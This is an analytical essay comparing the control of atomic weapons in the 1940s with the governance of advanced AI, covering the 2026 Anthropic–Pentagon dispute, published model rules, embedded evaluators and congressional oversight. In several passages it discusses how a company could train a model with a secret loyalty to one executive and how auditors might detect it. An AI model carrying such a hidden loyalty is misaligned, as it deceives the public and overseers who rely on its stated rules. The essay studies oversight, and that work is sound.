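Zaidi and Dafoe's most encouraging lesson is that a frightening technology can make extreme proposals respectable. In 1946, official American policy was to hand over the country's most powerful weapon to an international agency. They add that such a policy needs the support of people who care mainly about national power, who may drop it quickly. Baruch, for example, lost interest in international control once he could not get it on his own terms.

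Much of the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, although scientists kept explaining that a bomb mostly took industry, money and expertise. Scientists who favoured international control of atomic energy spent much of 1946 fighting over who would run it in the United States instead of examining the international plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is one case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American side. They also say AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, because private firms develop it, people all over the world already use it, and its dangers are harder to see than a destroyed city. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

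Later writers disagree about how ambitious international control of AI should be. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, which alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, an arrangement close to Oppenheimer's idea. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty and that agreements should make it easier for them to do so. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

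The later history of nuclear weapons supports partial measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian plants without owning them, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. For AI, the equivalent might be inspections of the largest data centres. Inspections would face the same trade-off as in 1946, since an inspector who could see what a data centre was running might steal it. Counting the chips and measuring how much computing they do would reveal less, and negotiators could start with those measures.

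### Secrecy and the 1946 act

Like COINTELPRO, the wartime bomb project needed many people, but this did little to restrain it because hardly any of its workers knew what they were making. By mid-1946 the government had spent about $2 billion on the bomb. During the war, only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, asked about a vast plant at Hanford in Washington state, but stopped when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. He learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945.

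The secret Quebec Agreement of 1943 placed one outside check on the United States, which could not use the bomb against another country without Britain's consent. By early 1946 the two governments had reduced this requirement to consultation, and in January 1948 they cancelled the agreement, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb.

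After the war Congress argued over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, with Lilienthal as its first chairman. The commission would make the bombs and keep them unless the president ordered it to hand them over to the military. The act didn't say who could order the use of the bombs.

### How one president came to decide alone

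The historian Alex Wellerstein traces the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to the days after Hiroshima. Truman had not been closely involved in planning the bombings. Stimson approved the order for them, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference". In an interview with Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, Wellerstein points to a journal entry in which Truman wrote that the target would be "purely military". He thinks Truman didn't understand that Hiroshima was a city until after the attack, and that he had no warning of the second bomb.

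Wellerstein's account is plausible but not certain, and he says it is an interpretation. Truman may have been reassuring himself in the journal, and the argument also relies on the absence of any record that Truman saw the final order.

The evidence for what came next is firmer. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

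The military kept asking for custody of the bombs. On 21 July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal told Truman that splitting control between civilians and soldiers could cause a fatal delay in a surprise attack. Wellerstein (2025) recounts the meeting from Lilienthal's diary. When the air force secretary compared the bomb to ordinary goods that improve as salesmen hear customers' complaints, Truman replied, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Truman turned Forrestal down two days later.

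In May the army secretary had also asked who could order an atomic attack, and suggested that the military chiefs might give the order themselves. In September the National Security Council answered in a paper, NSC-30, that the president alone would decide. In 1950 the White House said this was the rule "by law", but no such law existed.

Civilian possession of the bombs did not last. Truman sent nine to the military on Guam in 1951. According to a review by S-USIH, a society of historians, Wellerstein sees this as part of an unspoken deal in which the generals got some bombs and Truman could dismiss General Douglas MacArthur. By the time Eisenhower left office in 1961, the military held about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons. Newer bombs came ready to use, and commanders wanted them close at hand in case of a sudden attack. Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use them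 in certain emergencies, but the president's sole authority survived.

Alex Wellerstein's website describes Truman's reaction to Hiroshima as the major reason nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945. That claim seems too strong for the decades after Truman left office, when Soviet weapons gave his successors another reason not to use the bomb. It is more convincing for 1948, when the Soviet Union did not yet have one.

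Truman took sole control of the bomb to stop generals from using it too readily, but this arrangement gives no protection against a president who wants to use it. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had no legal power to block a nuclear launch, so this check would have worked only if officers had been willing to disobey the president.

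### A single national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of such an effort by 2027 or 2028. Supporters of a single project argue that it could protect its software from foreign spies and would not have to cut corners to beat American companies.

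Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the effects on racing and security unclear. A single project might be easier to guard, but it would be a more tempting target and might push China to go faster. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and on balance thought it was probably a bad idea.

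The history of the bomb supports the worry about concentrated power. The Manhattan Project was secret from most of Congress, and four years after the war Senator Brien McMahon still could not tell voters how many bombs the country had. A secret AI project would be harder to oversee, because officials can copy software without anything going missing. Merging the AI companies would also remove rivals that now keep one another in check. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous best score on Epoch AI's index of general ability by five points in November 2026, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

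### Could a lead of months become lasting dominance?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" with three steps. Once AI can do AI research, the advantage of the leader in AI keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to invent weapons or defences that no rival can match. Finally, it disarms its rivals or forces them to stop their own AI programmes. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

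The latest measured leads are small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for downloadable models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for attacking a rival. Both figures exclude unreleased systems, so the real gaps may be larger.

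The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months. A three-month lead in AI can matter more than that only if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the leader reaches a point where AI makes research ten times faster, and the follower reaches it three months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old speed. If both then move at the same faster speed, the gap stays the same. It keeps growing only if each advance makes the next one faster, and it shrinks if progress slows for everyone or the follower copies the leader.

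AI progress shows signs of such a speed-up. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal six months of progress at the earlier speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the speed, the four-year atomic monopoly would have lasted about five months.

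Predictions of a permanent lead in AI have not done well so far. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported in 2023, Anthropic said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level. One reason is copying, since a thief who copied an AI model could use it the same day, given enough chips. The Soviet Union still needed years to find uranium and build reactors after the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave it details of the American bomb.

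Whoever had a large lead in AI would also have to turn it into a lead in weapons. Drones and missile defences need factories, which take time to build, as the slow growth of the American arsenal shows. Any rival with nuclear missiles on submarines could also threaten the leader with a nuclear attack, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1947. Cyberattacks need no factories, so they are the most likely way for a short lead to matter.

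But if a state did get a large lead, the restraints of the 1940s would be weaker:

- The leader could run more copies of its best system as fast as it could get chips, whereas atomic bombs were scarce for years.
- Machines would not demonstrate to go home.
- Large data centres are easier to find than Soviet uranium plants were.

The same weaknesses might tempt states that are behind to sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt at dominance, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts. That threat might also start a war, and leaving several countries with strong AI would be a safer way to make such attempts less likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democracies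 and keeping the best systems available to many users.

### Who could give the order?

Within the leading state, the president would probably have the power to order an AI attack by default, as with the bomb, and that rule might be just as hard to change once people were used to it. Congress could act before then by requiring a second person's consent to any attack using the strongest systems. The Quebec Agreement suggests that even a foreign ally could have a veto, though the veto would need to be in a treaty that two governments can't quietly cancel.

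A civilian agency could also keep the most dangerous AI systems and release them to the military only on a recorded order. This arrangement worked in the 1940s because assembling a bomb took days anyway. AI acts in seconds, so generals would object, as Forrestal did, that a delay in the handover could be fatal.

That objection is much stronger for defence than for starting a war. A system that blocks incoming cyberattacks can't wait for permission, but a president who wants to attack first usually has time to ask. In 2016 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, introduced a bill that applied this distinction to nuclear weapons. The bill, which Congress has never passed, would have let the president respond to a nuclear attack but required a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike.

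## AI companies and the US government in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a person deciding. President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The company sued, and by December two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had punished it unlawfully.

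### A contract clause

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave other customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out the two uses. Anthropic had only written terms to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see what the Defense Department typed into Claude and couldn't change the model or shut it down once the department had installed it. The department was content with this arrangement at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

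That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

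On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

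Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Trump posted his order the next afternoon, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began dropping Claude within days. On 2 March Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Defense Department, called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a four-page memo. Two days later he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

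### Two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban within three weeks. She wrote that if the government was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). On 27 August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim. She reasoned in part that officials had kept discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which made it hard to believe that they feared sabotage.

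In April the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled for the Department of War by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

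| | San Francisco, August 2026 | Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law that Congress wrote in 2010 | Federal supply chain law of 2018 |
| Who is a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
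| No warning beforehand | Unlawful | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | Government may not enforce its wider ban | Department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. But the judges disagree about why the government acted. Lin's explanation fits the evidence better, since a department that only wanted a different contract had no need to forbid its suppliers from buying Claude for unrelated work. However, the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, not this wider ban.

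The case was still open in late November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. The government's appeal against Lin's first order was also undecided in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

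Under the appeals court's reading, a defense secretary could call almost any AI supplier a risk, not only Anthropic. Anthropic had said that it has no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Every AI developer shapes its models' behaviour in this way, and the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The reading might also cover a company that trained its military models to refuse unlawful orders, as some people propose, if the secretary thought the orders were lawful.

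Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and sabotage and didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's case is about democracy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made much the same point in a post that MeriTalk quotes.

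This argument is serious because voters can't remove Amodei, and Elon Musk's decision about Starlink near Crimea showed how a private owner's veto can affect a war. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for exceptions to the two limits. If so, that was a bad idea, because generals can plan around a fixed rule known in advance, but not around an exception that the company might refuse.

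Anthropic's side of the argument is that if Claude replaces the thousands of analysts it would take to read Americans' messages, the supplier is one of the few parties left outside the government who can refuse to take part. Anthropic didn't claim a right to direct operations. Amodei's public statement accepted that the department makes military decisions, and the only thing he declined to do was sell Claude for two purposes.

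Lin agreed that the department may choose any supplier it likes, so the remaining dispute is mostly about the punishment. Such a punishment can lead a company to accept a contract it would otherwise refuse on principle. Suppose a company would earn $100 million from a contract but would give up as much as $150 million to keep to its principles. It would turn the contract down. Now suppose that refusing also brings a label that costs it $1 billion in other business, unless a court cancels the label in time. If c is the chance that a court does so, refusing costs the company an expected 100 + 1,000(1 − c) million dollars. That is below 150 only when c is above 95%, so the company would now refuse only if it were almost certain of winning in court.

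These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did tell the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It refused to sign anyway, though a smaller company, or one with less confidence in the courts, might well have agreed.

One company's refusal also did little to limit the government. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". Suppliers are in a coordination game, like officers in a coup, because each has less reason to refuse if it expects the others to sell. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in their personal capacities. Companies that agreed to refuse together might break antitrust law.

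A better solution would be for Congress to decide. The argument that elected officials should set policy is strongest when legislators have set one, and "all lawful uses" permits a great deal where the law has gaps. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location records without a warrant. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a department policy that a secretary can rewrite. Oversight inside the department is also thin. Bot Mutiny reports that the Government Accountability Office found that only three of the department's ten Responsible AI jobs were filled in February 2026. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would apply to every supplier and every secretary, and nobody would have to rely on Amodei's judgement.

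### Rules the companies write for their models

Some AI companies also try to train their models to refuse to help people seize power. In January 2026 Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a long document it uses in training. The constitution forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to help prevent such seizures of power, as refusals by soldiers and officials did in the past.

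Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by looking at how someone is gaining it (for example, through an election or fraud), whether courts or voters can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Viktor Orbán's changes in Hungary would have been a hard case, because any single request, such as drafting a bill on judges' retirement, would have looked like ordinary legal work.

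OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says the company won't allow people to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. This rule is broader than Anthropic's and says less about what a model should do when a president or a chief executive asks for help.

Publishing the rules lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with them. But a company can quickly rewrite such a document, and it may not cover every model. When Anthropic published the constitution, it said the document was for its general-access models and didn't fully fit some specialised ones. Claude Gov, which Anthropic made for national security agencies, is a specialised model, so the rules may be weakest for those agencies. A company could also train a model to have a secret loyalty and leave the public document unchanged.

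### Assessors, auditors and state laws

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the evaluator METR access much like an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

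On 29 September, several companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, so the companies will be choosing auditors before the standards are settled. Anthropic is taking part even though the Pentagon still excludes it as a security risk.

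State laws are the only binding rules among these. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

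| Check | What it can do | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's refusal | Withhold a product for some uses | The supplier, or a government that punishes it or buys elsewhere |
| Published rules for models | Make a model refuse to help seize power | The company |
| Embedded assessors | See inside a company and publish | The company, by ending the agreement |
| White House accord | Commit companies to safety teams and auditors | The president, or any company that withdraws |
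| State laws | Require frameworks, incident reports and audits | State legislatures, Congress by overriding them, or courts |
| Federal courts | Cancel unlawful orders | Congress can narrow the laws they apply, and presidents choose new judges |

A company can remove three of these six by itself, and it can withdraw from a fourth. State laws are harder to remove, although in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

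However, the state laws weren't written to address seizures of power. California defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and financial damage, so a model that secretly obeyed one executive would probably not count until it had hurt people. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount OpenAI takes in about every ten and a half minutes at its reported revenue of $50 billion a year.

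### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require the leading developers to assess the risks of their systems, have outsiders test them and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block training it judged too risky. Once a developer had a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

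Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often ask for regulation because it keeps competitors out. Sacks has some grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and that rule would cost it little. A large company can also spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a new one can.

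The waiting period fits the accusation less well. If Chinese developers didn't wait too, a 90-day wait could use up the whole three-month lead over the best downloadable Chinese model, and a company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to choose that. But if all the American companies had to wait, none of them could use the time to overtake Anthropic.

Whatever Amodei's motives, the power to block training deserves more attention than it has had. An honest regulator could use it to stop a company from building a dangerous system. But in February 2026 it would have belonged to an administration that was looking for ways to hurt Anthropic, and "too risky" is at least as open to interpretation as "supply chain risk". Congress could give the power to an independent commission, though after the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 a president can probably fire the commissioners. It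 might be safer to make the regulator get a judge's approval before blocking anything, and to let the company see the evidence and reply. Lin found that Anthropic got no such chance before the government acted.

### Which humans are in charge?

AI leaders also argued that month about whether people should ever hand decisions over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give superintelligent AI power over many decisions, and often should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported keeping humans in control. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern a society from letting it do a job such as driving a car.

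The distinction between having AI do jobs and letting it rule is sensible, but plenty of work falls between the two, such as deciding whose taxes to audit or which protesters to investigate. A government that automated enough of these jobs would have changed how it governs without ever deciding to let AI rule. "Keeping humans in control" also doesn't specify which humans, so a dictator with an obedient robot army would satisfy it.

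The historian Jill Lepore takes up both problems in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). By "artificial state" she means the digital communications systems that governments and companies use to automate public debate and come to control it. Simon (2026), in *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*, reports that Lepore started from the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that totalitarianism and automation both make human beings superfluous. Lepore argues that a few billionaires, among them Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, control the artificial state, even though machines seem to run it.

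Her evidence is a history of how campaigns have used data since the late 1950s. She told an early part of it in *If Then* (2020), about the Simulmatics Corporation, which sorted American voters into 480 types and sold its predictions to John F. Kennedy's campaign in 1960. Nobody has shown that the predictions changed the result. The larger argument has the same weakness, because a long record of politicians buying such tools doesn't prove that the tools control voters. Fidesz, for example, lost in 2026 despite AI propaganda in its favor.

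Lepore is more persuasive about what citizens stop doing. In the interview with Simon, she contrasts posting about politics online with going to a polling station and talking to the neighbours who check people in. In Hungary, the people at the polling stations helped make the count hard to falsify, so her point isn't only nostalgic. She doesn't think the decline is inevitable, and points to a growing backlash against technology, including a proposal in New York to halt data centre construction.

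In February, Anthropic, one of the most valuable private companies in the world, lost its federal customers after two social media posts. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that billionaires are in control. The political theorist David Runciman's account in *The Handover* (2023) fits these events better. He argues that people built powerful artificial agents centuries ago, namely states and corporations, which can own property, make war and outlive everyone who works for them, and which have no conscience. He sees AI as the newest such agent and thinks much depends on how it combines with the older ones.

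On this view, the dispute was between two of the older machines over the use of a new one, and it isn't obvious that ordinary people should simply back either side. But the comparison is limited, since Runciman's older machines have been bearable partly because they need people to cooperate, and an AI system that did a ministry's work would not need that cooperation.

### Madison's test

In *Federalist* 51 (1788), James Madison didn't expect rulers to be virtuous, so he wanted the people running each branch of government to have the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. The same test applies to arrangements like these, because a body that lacks either the means or the motives to resist won't protect anyone for long.

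Federal judges are a fairly strong check on the president. They can cancel a president's order, and they have little to fear from him because they keep their jobs for life. Their main weakness is that they can be slow. Lin's final ruling came exactly six months after Trump's post. State governments have strong reasons to resist the president, particularly where the other party is in power, but Congress can override them.

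Congress has more means to act than anyone else, because it can pass laws, control spending and demand documents. Madison assumed that its members would defend its authority out of ambition. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that members mostly defend their party instead, so the majority resists a president of the other party and helps one of its own. If they are right, the new Democratic majority will have a motive its predecessor lacked to look into the Pentagon's use of AI, but may lose that motive under a Democratic president.

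Companies can refuse the government as long as it can't ruin them for it, though their motives are mixed. Anthropic has built its reputation and recruited its staff on promises about safety, which gave it reasons to hold out. But it has also filed to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders may care more about government contracts.

The embedded assessors are the newest of these checks, and METR's work at Anthropic has already produced enough to test them.

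METR has access to a lot of internal data, which it used in its November estimate of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In this case it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but readers can't check it. METR could still publish its conclusions, and it said separately that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

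Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Given the timing, METR's work may have had some influence.

METR, however, can only write reports and has no power to stop Anthropic from doing anything. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners are backed by a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices or remove its managers. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, so METR depends for its access on the company it is monitoring, which is the kind of dependence Madison wanted to avoid.

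METR's motives are better, because its reputation depends on people believing its findings. But it needs the companies to keep giving it access, and its staff work every day among people they might one day want as colleagues. Bank examiners had the same problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up, even though they had legal powers and secure government jobs.

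METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI is helpful because if one company removed it, the public could ask why the other hadn't. But a mistake by METR, or pressure on it, would affect the oversight of two of the strongest developers at once, so it is good that OpenAI also chose three others.

It also matters what the assessors examine. METR's November estimate was about the pace of progress. A company could pass a review of that kind while its chief executive kept an unrestricted model for himself. To find a secret loyalty in a model, assessors would have to examine the training data, the instructions staff gave during training, and records of who used the strongest models and for what.

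Congress could fix most of these faults by law. It could give assessors a right of entry that a company can't withdraw, pay them from a levy on all large developers, and move them between companies every few years. It could also let them show redacted passages to a congressional committee, which would judge whether the company had a good reason to hide them. METR sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it, whereas the Church Committee's investigators saw the FBI's files because senators could demand them.
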